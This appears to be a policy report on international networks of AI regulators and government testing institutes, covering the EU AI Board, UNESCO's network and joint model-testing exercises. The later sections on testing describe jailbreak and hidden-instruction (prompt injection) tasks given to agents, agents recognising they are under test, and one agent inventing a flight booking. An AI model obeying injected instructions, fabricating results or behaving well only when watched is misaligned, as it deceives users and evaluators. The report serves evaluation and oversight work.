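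The figures are only an illustration, and their weakest assumption is independence. The same few AI developers talk to every regulator. If ten authorities all rely on one company's account of its own safety tests, they will learn little by comparing notes. The comparison becomes useful when at least one of them has run its own tests on the model.

Shared tools raise the same issue. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes already use Inspect, the British institute's testing software. A blind spot in it could affect all of them. But its code is public, so a sceptical member can look for one, which a regulator can't do with a company's private test.

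### Safeguards and their record

Published minutes would have helped in Basel, where researchers needed a leak to learn how countries had voted. The best evidence for openness is Lall's comparison of two stages of one reform. In 2009 the G20 governments set the agenda for Basel III in public, and the IIF's Dallara complained that "political forces are driving the reform agenda". In 2010 the details went back to closed subcommittees. The committee then kept a new limit on borrowing non-binding until at least 2018 and relaxed a test of whether banks could meet sudden withdrawals. Public anger was fading by then as economies recovered, so secrecy may explain only part of the change.

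The EDPB publishes its binding decisions, so outsiders know what Ireland first proposed. However, officials need privacy to admit their failures to each other. A network could keep training and case discussions off the record but publish how members vote on rules and which companies they consulted. Peru's telecoms and energy regulators do part of this by publishing each comment on a proposal with the reason for accepting or rejecting it. Von Knebel thinks this strengthens legitimacy, but gives no evidence that companies have less influence over these regulators.

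There is less direct evidence on funding rules, but the history of single agencies suggests caution about money from industry. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded partly by fees from the lenders it regulated, and Kwak writes that it seemed to attract them by promising lax rules. It even let one lender, IndyMac, backdate an injection of capital to look healthier. Drug companies' fees fund much of the review of new medicines in the United States, where approvals have become faster and more drugs have been withdrawn afterwards, according to von Knebel. That is a correlation, and patients may gain more from earlier access than they lose. Networks funded by members' fees avoid industry money, though a member that contributes most of the budget can still dominate.

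Cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before joining a company they regulated, address a real but narrow problem. Research summarised by von Knebel found that commissioners who later joined industry became more supportive of it in their last year in office. Other studies found that companies often prefer to hire tough regulators, which gives officials a reason to be good at their jobs. A long wait may also deter recruits, which matters for AI bodies that can't match the companies' salaries.

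The Basel evidence is about people who move from large banks into regulation, and a rule about leaving office doesn't address those moves. Recusal from decisions about a former employer, which Sweeney has promised, fits the problem better. But recusal becomes impractical in a unit of 40 people if many of them come from the same three or four companies.

Seats for civil society have a mixed record. A few seats achieved little in the EU's expert group, where others had most of the votes. Consultation alone can be even weaker. In 2003 the US agency that supervises national banks proposed to free them from more state laws and received over 2,700 comments. Kwak reports that most of the letters other than form letters opposed the plan, but the agency kept the core of it. Research cited by Moss and Carpenter suggests that consumer representatives are effective when they share a clear purpose and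 have legitimacy and expertise. Expertise costs money, and Canada's energy regulator pays non-profit groups and individuals to prepare for its hearings. Timing matters as much. Small banks and credit unions wrote detailed objections to the Basel drafts, but the main choices had already been made.

An agency's own competence may be the safeguard most relevant to peer learning. Moss and Carpenter describe a comparison of three American public health agencies with the bureau that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies had developed their own scientific expertise and kept more independence from the industries they regulate. Expertise may not explain the difference, because gun dealers have unusually strong political allies. But a regulator who can run a test herself needs to take less on trust, including what a colleague in another country tells her about a company.

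## Which networks of AI overseers exist, and what do they do?

AI overseers can now learn from one another through several networks, whose members' powers differ a great deal. An inspector may learn abroad how to question an AI developer, but she can use that skill at home only if her agency has the power to question developers.

| Network | Start | Members | What members can do with a lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
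| EU AI Board | September 2024 | The 27 member states, often through ministries | Shape guidance, national laws and budgets |
| Market surveillance subgroup of the Board | Autumn 2025 | National market surveillance authorities, the EDPS and the Commission | Inspect products, order changes, impose fines |
| UNESCO's Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities | June 2025 | Regulators and related bodies worldwide | Depends on the country, which may have no AI law |
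| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | November 2024 | Government testing bodies | Test models, mostly without power over companies |
| International Network for Digital Regulation Cooperation | June 2023 | National forums of digital regulators | Apply existing laws on competition, privacy and communications |

### The EU's enforcers

The AI Board met ten times between September 2024 and November 2026. The AI Office is its secretariat. According to the European Commission, the Board's work includes discussing draft guidelines and advising governments on innovation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway attend as observers, and Moldova first did so in September 2026.

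Many of the people who attend network meetings don't inspect anything. On one European Commission attendance list, eight of the eleven countries from Lithuania to Sweden in the alphabet sent a ministry, and only Portugal, Romania and Spain sent an agency. A ministry official who hears how Spain supervises AI may be able to improve a bill or a budget at home, which helps if the authority there lacks powers or money. She has less use for advice on how to interview a vendor.

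A single meeting's agenda can be so full that it leaves little time to discuss any one case in detail. According to *AI Board* (Caimmi, 2026), at the meeting on 17 September 2026 the Commission described the abilities of the most advanced models, recent incidents and its own enforcement work. Members also discussed the new transparency rules, AI literacy, cooperation in market surveillance and the bodies that assess products before sale. They then heard about a plan for facilities to test how good advanced AI is at hacking.

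In November, members also shared their experience of banned practices and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) adds that the Board endorsed new rules under which it will elect a chair for two years. Ireland, which held the rotating presidency of the EU Council, chaired both autumn meetings. The Board has a permanent secretariat, so it was unlikely to lapse between hosts as some anti-corruption networks did, but a two-year chair has more time to complete a training programme.

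The Board's published work is mostly guidance and formal approvals. With the Commission, it confirmed that two voluntary codes for companies were adequate, one on general-purpose models and one on labelling AI-generated content. One subgroup worked with the EU's medical device group on an FAQ about how the AI Act and the medical device laws fit together. Another asked every country where it needed new or clearer technical standards. These documents can save inspectors time, but they don't show what anyone learned from the meetings, and the Commission has published no measure of that.

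Inspectors are more likely to meet in the market surveillance subgroup, which EU law calls an administrative cooperation group (ADCO). In its invitation to join, *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups* (2025), the European Commission asked each country for one technical-level representative and a substitute. Only the authorities and the Commission may attend, so inspectors can discuss companies without those companies present. Notifying authorities have a separate subgroup.

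Each country is limited to one representative, which is few where many regulators share the work. Finland's representative would have to brief the energy authority, the medicines agency and several others. The limit seems flexible in practice, since both of Malta's market surveillance authorities sent someone to a meeting in Rome in June 2026.

At that meeting, members compared their progress, worked on common tools for evaluating AI systems and discussed how to build capacity, according to IDPC (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. The two Maltese officials wrote up the breakout groups' discussions of how well prepared the member states were. If the subgroup asked the same questions every year, the answers would show which authorities were making progress, but not whether the meetings had helped them. No published figures exist on either point.

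National inspectors also supervise slightly less than the original Act assigned them. Since the AI Omnibus, the AI Office supervises AI inside the largest online platforms and, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. An inspector in Lisbon is therefore more likely to examine a small vendor's recruitment software than ChatGPT. She needs a method that works on hundreds of modest products, and the AI Office's evaluators don't specialise in that.

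The most promising idea on the September agenda was a possible programme to second market surveillance staff to the EDPS, which supervises the AI systems of the EU's own institutions. Its head, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, described the work to members of the European Parliament in March. *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* (Wiewiórowski, 2026) explains that the EDPS has created a separate AI unit, partly with staff from its other units, and has made a first map of the institutions' potentially high-risk systems, which are most concentrated in security and justice and in employment. Seconded staff could therefore study the same types of system they will have to inspect at home.

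However, the EDPS is new to this work too. It started a pilot sandbox partly to find out whether it could run a proper one with its current staff. When it asked the institutions whether they used any banned AI practices, they reported none. Until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, visitors would mostly be helping their hosts work out a method, which may still be worthwhile but isn't the same as learning from experienced regulators.

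### UNESCO's global network

Authorities outside the EU's system can't join the market surveillance subgroup, but most could join the Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities (GNAIS), which UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, launched in Bangkok in June 2025.

The network built on a Dutch project. In October 2023 the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI), UNESCO and the European Commission began this EU-funded work to prepare national authorities for the AI Act. According to RDI's *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands* (2023), UNESCO would survey how countries supervise AI, write case studies, collect best practices and organise training, and RDI would put UNESCO in touch with similar authorities in other EU countries. Some of these authorities already met in the European Working Group of Competent Authorities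 on AI. In *Implementing the AI Act In Practice Panel*, the group's chair, Janssen, hoped the work with UNESCO would produce methods of supervision that authorities could use.

The working group met near Lisbon in March 2025. Nobareg's *Annotated agenda* (2025), which contains the notes of a Nordic-Baltic group of digital officials, lists nine breakout subjects, from banned practices to incident reporting, and a UNESCO workshop. The officials particularly liked one of the project's training tools, a simulated AI incident that participants handle as the supervisor would, and discussed adapting it to other laws.

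A simulation is probably the closest a new authority can get to a real case before its first one. Trainers can score a team, for instance by noting how long it takes to ask the company for the system's logs, and score it again on a different incident a year later. Nobody has published such scores. The European Commission's page on the project lists training sessions, roundtables and a closing event, but no results.

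In November 2025 the project produced UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities*, a collection of eight papers that followed an expert roundtable in May. Staff of public authorities wrote two of them, one from Brazil's data protection authority on sandboxes and one from Portugal's cybersecurity centre on coordination between sectors. Most of the other writers work for think tanks, research institutes or other non-profit groups, so their papers are outside advice to supervisors rather than peer learning.

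In the opening paper, Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute argues that AI supervisors can't simply copy the methods of aviation or nuclear safety. Engineers can specify an aircraft in advance, whereas an AI system's behaviour depends on its data and the setting in which people use it. He therefore wants supervisors to monitor systems continuously and keep a library of past cases, failures and remedies. New supervisors would start by naming someone responsible for oversight and building the library. A network could speed up this modest first step, since fifty authorities will collect instructive failures faster than one if they are willing to write them down.

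UNESCO also writes that the European working group and the Nordic-Baltic group have shown how shared experience can help authorities prepare faster. It doesn't compare them with authorities outside those groups, and the Nordic-Baltic group is an odd example. According to the Nordic Council of Ministers' *Working group on regulatory issues related to digitalisation*, officials set up the group in 2022 to work on EU laws, including the AI Act. By April 2025, seven months before UNESCO's report, its mandate no longer included AI. Its members were also at very different stages by June 2026, when Denmark had named its AI authorities and Estonia had named none.

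The notes contain another example of the risk of learning from peers too early. They describe Austria's approach to the AI Act as pragmatic and a possible model for others, but fourteen months later Austria had still not named either of its authorities.

GNAIS admits a wider range of bodies than these European groups. Besides AI regulators, it accepts bodies that deal with data protection, cybersecurity, digital governance or innovation oversight, according to UNESCO's *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa* (2026). Its first members met behind closed doors at the Bangkok forum to discuss priorities, and Luxembourg's data protection authority sent its head of AI (CNPD, 2025). UNESCO launched a separate network for civil society and academics at the same forum, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation*.

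GNAIS's broad membership helps countries where no agency is officially the AI regulator. But a cybersecurity agency and a data protection authority do different jobs, so a member may find few others with similar problems. Members would probably learn more if GNAIS divided them into small groups by task, such as auditing recruitment software.

UNESCO has been looking for more African members for the network. On 31 March 2026 it held an information session in Libreville for officials and researchers from Gabon. Stéphane Nze-Nguema of UNESCO's local office said that Gabon would be the first French-speaking African country to join, and the first in its subregion. Gabon has a technical committee on AI and is still writing its national AI strategy. Its officials could use what they learn to design an authority with the right powers, but they would have no inspections to practise on. UNESCO lists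 peer learning as one of the network's purposes but has not yet published evidence that members have learned anything.

### Government testers

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science test AI models. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US founded it in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They agreed to share research and develop common ways to test advanced AI. The network cannot regulate companies, and neither can most of its members, although the EU's AI Office can.

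The members adopted the present name in December 2025. By then the old one no longer described them well. The British institute had replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in February, and in June the US government had turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A name about measurement probably makes it easier for American officials to take part, because it doesn't suggest that members are preparing rules. It is also fairly accurate, since governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to count a model's wrong answers.

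A tester can use a colleague's method almost at once, on the next model her institute receives. Before a market surveillance inspector can use the same method, somebody has to turn a test of a general-purpose model into a question for a vendor, or into evidence that would hold up on appeal. The testers' joint exercises compare models and methods, so they don't measure what the staff have learned.

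### Forums within one country

Some regulators learn from other agencies in their own country. The UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in July 2020, and the financial regulator joined in April 2021. Cramer's *Collaborative Oversight* describes similar forums that the Netherlands, Ireland, Australia and Canada have since set up. Each forum's members all work for one country, so these are not transgovernmental networks. The members do different jobs, but they work in the same legal system and often oversee the same companies.

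The DRCF runs an internal group in which its four members teach each other how to audit AI systems. In November 2025 the regulators compared their legal powers to investigate AI, and in March 2026 they discussed how to use formal information requests, including how to word them to get more useful answers from companies. Later sessions will cover testing live systems and testing with synthetic data. The group also plans to invite outside experts, and regulators outside the DRCF can ask to join, according to DRCF (2026).

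All four regulators already have powers and open cases, so an official could use a tip from the March session in a letter to a company the same week. That is a big advantage over networks whose members are waiting for a law. The DRCF writes that pooling experience is already helping to speed up learning, but it supports this only with praise from its chief executive and an official at Ofcom, the communications regulator. A better and fairly easy test would be for each regulator to compare how many of its information requests needed a follow-up before and after March.

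In June 2023 the national forums formed the International Network for Digital Regulation Cooperation, which the DRCF leads. The network has done much less than the forums themselves. Its clearest output, according to Cramer, is a workshop with the OECD in November 2024, which had four sessions and speakers from public agencies, universities, law firms and some companies. No one has published a measure of what officials have gained from the network. None of the national forums had yet produced joint regulation when Cramer studied them. The DRCF has a website full of reports that a regulator elsewhere could use to set up a similar forum, but the Irish forum had no website and offered such a regulator almost nothing to learn from.

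### Who belongs to several networks, and who to none

Membership overlaps most in Europe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is an observer on the AI Board, a full member of its market surveillance subgroup and a member of the European Data Protection Board. The Data Protection Board has no role in enforcing the AI Act, as Supervisor Wojciech Wiewiórowski told members of parliament, but its members still exchange information about AI cases under the GDPR. In Malta, the data protection authority is also the market surveillance authority for AI in policing, border control, justice and elections, so its staff may discuss the same product with foreign colleagues in both the AI and data protection networks.

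Some overlap between networks is useful, because an official who knows what data protection authorities asked OpenAI can raise the same questions in the AI Act group. But overlap also takes time, and officials may struggle to keep track of who meets where. In April 2025 the Nordic-Baltic group had about 1 million Danish kroner (roughly €134,000) for its work up to October 2026. One proposal was to use the money to map the EU's governance boards and their overlaps.

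Other EU countries have had no settled representative to send. According to Brinsa, the Commission's public list of national contacts, last updated on 7 September 2026, still showed several member states with no designated authority. The Commission had advised such countries to nominate people from the bodies they expected to appoint. This is better than sending nobody, but if the government later chooses a different body, that body starts without the contacts and knowledge the first one gained.

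Enforcers outside Europe have fewer networks to join. South Korea helped found the testers' network, but a ministry enforces its AI Basic Act, and the ministry's inspectors need to know how to build a case as well as how to test a model. GNAIS is the only network described here that could bring them together with European market surveillance inspectors. Kenya was the only African country among the testers' founders, and all five countries with digital regulators' forums in Cramer's study are rich. GNAIS is therefore the most realistic option for a regulator like Malawi's, but how much it would learn there depends on whether the stronger agencies take part and send people who have done inspections.

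US policy makes that less certain. In July 2025, a month after GNAIS began, the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026, so American agencies are unlikely to become active members. According to Uuk, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen acknowledged in autumn 2026 that Washington opposes international regulation of AI because it fears such regulation would harm innovation. Virkkunen still called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. Membership doesn't guarantee that cooperation. The British institute briefly lost access to new American models in September.

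China was not among the founders of the testers' network, and the United States seems unlikely to welcome Chinese officials there because the two countries are rivals. But China is a member of UNESCO, so its authorities could join GNAIS just as the Americans leave. The two governments with the most influence over advanced AI developers could then be in different networks.

If an authority in Kenya received complaints about a product built on a Chinese model, the testers' network might help it examine the model. But the authority's inspectors would need a contact in China to find out what the developer had told the Chinese regulator.

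## What have AI safety institutes learned from testing models together?

Members of the testers' network tested the same AI models together three times between November 2024 and July 2025, and published their mistakes along with the results. Their pilot measured one agency's work before and after its colleagues checked it. The tax and data protection networks have published no such measurement.

### A score that was six points too low

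The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024, and their technical staff met every week. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, so they didn't need the company's cooperation. One of the tests, GSM8K, consists of school maths word problems. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the pilot (AISI stands for AI Safety Institute or, in Britain, AI Security Institute).

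All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples. Yet the highest and lowest of the three scores differed by more than five percentage points.

The teams exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to two settings. The institutes had set different limits on the length of a response, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). A model that reasons at length can hit the limit before it reaches its final answer, and the test then marks a correct solution as wrong. The institutes also used different programs to pick the final answer out of the model's text. A program that expects "18" may miss "18 dollars", with the same result.

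Once the teams had fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the American test and 94.8% for the British one. Singapore's test had been marking about six in every hundred answers as wrong when they were correct.

This is an unusually clear case of officials correcting each other. The institutes know the cause of the error and have scores from before and after the correction, and maths problems have right answers, so the teams did more than agree on a common number. Singapore's engineers might never have questioned a score of 89.9%, which looks plausible on its own. They could perhaps have caught the error without a network by comparing their score with the developer's, as the network now recommends, but nobody can do that with a new test or an unreleased model. The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points, more than their margins of error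 (0.6 and 0.5) would explain, and Singapore AISI does not say why.

### Three scores and no mistake

The institutes also used SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Its usual score, F1, combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the model gave):

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

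A model with a precision of 90% and a recall of 60% gets an F1 of 72%. The formula penalises a model that does well on one and badly on the other. The three institutes prompted the same model in different ways:

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

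The American team had also spent extra time improving its instructions for this test. Because nobody had made an error, the institutes reported a range of scores for different set-ups.

This gap probably matters more to a regulator than the parsing error. A company that wants to show its model is bad at something dangerous, such as hacking, can test it with basic instructions and truthfully report a low score. An evaluator who has seen one model score both 73 and 83 knows to ask how hard the company tried to get a high score.

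### Ten languages and an AI grader

The American institute also gave Llama a knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Swahili and Yoruba. In February 2025 the members asked whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages.

Singapore ran up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The members translated or checked over 6,000 prompts for the test. Some prompts asked for help with a crime, a breach of copyright or an invasion of privacy, and others were jailbreaks, which try to trick the model into ignoring its rules. People who spoke each language then judged whether the answers were acceptable, and a third AI model graded the same answers (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

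The human judges rated 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's as acceptable on average. Answers in other languages were usually slightly worse than those in English. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of them.

The AI grader disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The most common disagreements were over answers in which the model gave a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test needs and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human judge rejected it because the detail amounted to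 help.

The human judgements have weaknesses too. Most languages had few judges and little cross-checking, and some judges changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. After feedback on this exercise, Singapore moved the AI grader's verdicts to a separate sheet so that they wouldn't influence the judges. The verdicts may therefore have swayed some judges in February, in which case the real disagreement between people and the AI grader was larger.

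The Canadian team, which judged the Cantonese answers, noticed that a prompt meant to test respect for copyright involved T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", although Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A request that is improper in one country can be lawful in another, so adapting a shared test requires someone who knows the local law as well as the language.

The members also ran more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts. This time they agreed on prompts and settings before they started, evidently applying the pilot's main lesson. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that agreeing in advance sped up the review compared with the pilot, but gives no figure for the time saved.

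### Agents in nine languages

In July 2025 the network published its largest exercise, which tested AI agents. Agents are systems that plan, use tools such as email or a web browser, and carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists about 70 contributors. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity.

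For the fraud and leaks strand, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Kenya's results for Kiswahili show how much the pass rate depended on the type of task:

| Task | What the agent must do to pass | Pass rate in Kiswahili, both agents |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport | Refuse | 23% |
| The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden malicious instruction | Help the user without obeying the hidden instruction | 55% |
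| The request is harmless but vague or risky, such as posting notes that include a password | Ask for clarification, or leave out the sensitive part | 50% |

Across all nine languages, the better agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the weaker one 23%. These rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent could fail without doing any harm, for example by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

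Two other AI models graded the agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts their average disagreement with human judges at about 23% and 28%, higher than for any language in the February exercise. The graders were usually too lenient. When one task told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, they classed the request as harmless. But Japan found that one grader was much too strict about hidden instructions, passing 29% of one agent's work in Japanese while human judges passed 58%. Testers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because the direction of the error depends on the type of task.

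Smaller members did work that the larger ones could not easily have done. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, and judged the answers in Kiswahili, where the AI graders disagreed with people on about 40% of tasks. Its team found that the weaker agent refused none of the 29 openly malicious requests for sensitive information. The better agent shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who wanted them. France noticed that the AI grader's instructions included identifying each task's type, which the testers already knew, and tried a version without that step. South Korea varied how random a model's answers were and found no significant effect on safety.

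Kenya probably learned more about judging agents than about building a test, because Singapore ran the Kiswahili tasks on its own software. But Kenyan staff also helped analyse the cybersecurity results, so they saw some of the engineering.

The British, Australian and EU teams ran the cybersecurity strand on two open models, using two sets of hacking puzzles. Problems with the tests contributed to many failures. On one puzzle set, a keyword search found signs of trouble with the test environment, such as a failed download, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. On one puzzle, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions were to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py". Reading transcripts revealed this error, as it had revealed Singapore's in the pilot.

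Results also varied between attempts. On about half of the puzzles in the easier set, each model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. The fraud and leaks strand reported only one run per agent and language, so its figures for any one language are rough.

The United States played a smaller part in each successive exercise. It ran tests in the pilot and gave input on the cybersecurity tests in February 2025, but did not take part in July. The other nine members of the network took part in both 2025 exercises. The July cybersecurity tests still used a version of one puzzle set that the US testing body had built.

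### Singapore and South Korea try the same tasks

The network does not seem to have run a fourth exercise. The closest equivalent is a project in which the Singaporean and South Korean institutes gave three AI agents routine office work, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund. They checked whether the agents did the job and kept private data confidential. The institutes used the same tasks, but each built its own test system to see whether the results would match.

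At first, the institutes' results did not match. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that the best agent completed the task correctly and safely in 39% of Singapore's runs and 8% of South Korea's. It attributes the gap to differences in the set-up and in the software that connects a model to its tools.

The institutes refined the design and ran 12 tasks, of which each side wrote six. The table shows the percentage of runs that were entirely correct and safe, from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026).

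| Who wrote the tasks | Agent | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| Singapore | B | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| Singapore | C | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| South Korea | A | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| South Korea | B | 36.4 | 31.7 |
| South Korea | C | 19.2 | 18.3 |

The average gap between the institutes shrank from about 15 points to about 6, and within each set of tasks both ranked the agents in the same order. Some of this improvement probably came from what the institutes learned in the first round, but the tasks and the mix of models had also changed, so it is unclear how much. One gap of 23 points remained. With a gap that large, a regulator might receive a score of 58% from one competent tester when another would have reported 35%. Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce on independently built systems, even when the testers share the tasks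 and the scoring criteria.

Grading improved more clearly. The institutes replaced broad questions, such as whether an email disclosed sensitive information, with narrow ones, such as whether it disclosed any API keys (the passwords that programs use). They also scored safety separately from success at the task, and did not count a safety question if the agent never got far enough to face the risk. In January, the AI grader agreed with people on 82% of the safety criteria in both Singapore's and South Korea's samples. In the June report, it agreed with them on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in South Korea's.

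These figures are not directly comparable with the 23% and 28% from July 2025, when people and AI graders each gave one verdict on a whole task. For whole tasks, agreement in Singapore's sample was 91.7%. Still, the institutes had found a weakness in a joint exercise and built a test that largely avoided it. Four South Korean researchers contributed to the language exercise, the agent exercise and this project, so the project didn't depend on passing the lessons to new staff.

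### What went into the 2026 guide

The network (NAAIMES) completed its first best practice document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, who assess models for governments and businesses, and covers existing tests that a program or an AI model can grade.

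Much of its advice would have prevented problems the members had run into. Evaluators should record the model version, the prompts and all the settings, keep full logs, start with small runs, and check an AI grader against human judgement on a representative sample. They should also investigate large differences between their scores and those the developer published.

The guide also covers the effort that separated the three scores on the reading test. Evaluators may adjust their prompts to bring out what a model can do, but not on the questions they use for the final score, because they may end up with a prompt that happens to suit those questions. As a starting point, the guide suggests using two to five questions for a first look, 70–80% for adjusting prompts and the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

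For small tests, that leaves very few questions. A 200-question test might base its final score on only 50. If the model gets 90% of those right, the 95% margin of error is about eight points either way, larger than the effect of Singapore's parsing error. NAAIMES warns that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more.

It is hard to tell how much of the guide came from the joint exercises. The guide builds mainly on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American testers, and refers readers to that guidance at almost every step. NIST (2026) wrote in February that the members' early consensus reflected many of its testers' own efforts, and that the testers would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". The United States therefore probably shaped the guide more than some countries that did far more of the joint testing.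 Raustiala called this kind of influence regulatory export, and it needn't make the advice worse.

### How quickly the methods age

The members acknowledged in November 2024 that the maths and reading tests they used were probably saturated, meaning that strong models all scored too high to be told apart. This didn't matter for the pilot, which compared testers rather than models, but it would be a serious problem for a regulator who adopted the same tests for supervision.

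Findings about particular test settings may also become outdated. In the July 2025 cybersecurity tests, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, and UK AISI warned that this might not hold for more capable models. The 2026 guide cites a later British study of hacking tasks in which higher limits raised success rates. A tester who had copied the 2025 limit could have underestimated a newer model.

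The hardest problem is that models sometimes detect that they are being tested. In July 2025 one agent agreed to create a false identity and use it to apply for a US social security number, and wrote that it was important to use "such simulations" responsibly. The testers counted at least two such cases in English for one agent and five for the other. They thought crude fake details had often revealed the test, so Singapore and South Korea replaced phone numbers like 123-45678-9 with realistic ones and hid the signs that a website was running on the testers' own computer.

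In the June 2026 report, agents openly mentioned a test in only one task, booking a flight. When the booking site wouldn't open, one agent decided it was in a demonstration and made up a reservation. But the institutes could only count what the agents wrote down, and NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so. It calls measuring this an open research problem. Better disguises may therefore have made agents notice tests less often, or only mention them less often. A regulator who relies on a shared test needs to know which, because a model that recognises tests might behave well only when it notices one.

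The guide also leaves out agents, although they were the subject of the network's most recent joint exercise. UK AISI says the next round of guidance will pay particular attention to them. The procedures for finding mistakes should stay useful longer than the tests, because exchanging transcripts and checking an AI grader against human judgments would work just as well for agents.

### Has any of it reached an enforcer?

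Most participants already had engineers or researchers, and they mainly learned how to run better tests. The clearest link to enforcement is the EU's AI Office, which was one of the three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The office's enforcement powers took effect a year later. Its safety unit has also written for the network's series on open questions in evaluation, according to ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian contribution to the series.

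The AI Office can use the lessons directly because, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, companies should show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible. An official who has seen the same model get different scores from different teams knows which settings and logs to request. As of December 2026, the Commission hadn't published a decision that draws on the exercises, but the office had held its powers for only four months.

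National market surveillance authorities are further removed from this testing. They will mostly inspect finished products, while Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that much of the research on evaluation has concentrated on the underlying models. No one took part in the published exercises as a market surveillance inspector, and it is unclear whether anyone has passed the results on to inspectors.

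Some of the findings would help an inspector with no engineering training. Suppose a vendor reports that an AI grader approved 95% of its chatbot's answers in Finnish. An inspector who knew about the results in Japanese and Telugu would ask how many of those answers a Finnish speaker had checked. She would still have to decide what the vendor's reply means for the product, and the network's guide doesn't cover how to interpret results.

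## When is a network better than hiring, pooled experts or a central body?

An inspector who can't interpret a test result could learn how from colleagues abroad. Her government could also hire people who already know how, let its agencies share a few specialists, pay outsiders to assess AI systems, or help set up an international body. The best option depends mostly on what the agency lacks.

### Hiring people who already know how

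The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, who come from AI companies, universities and the intelligence services. Its funding of £66 million a year is about nine times the $10 million its American counterpart will receive in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article.

The institute can recruit them partly because it pays more than the civil service normally does for digital jobs. According to the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an open-ended recruitment notice, most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, a "technical allowance" of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. Researchers can apply even if their ideas don't fit any current team. The notice also offers access to unreleased models and freedom to do research without pressure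 to build a product. The Star reports that many staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a government "tour of duty".

Including the pension contribution, a specialist at the top level costs the institute about £167,000 a year before payroll taxes. A hundred of them would cost about £17 million, a quarter of the budget, so most of the budget presumably goes to computing, grants and other staff.

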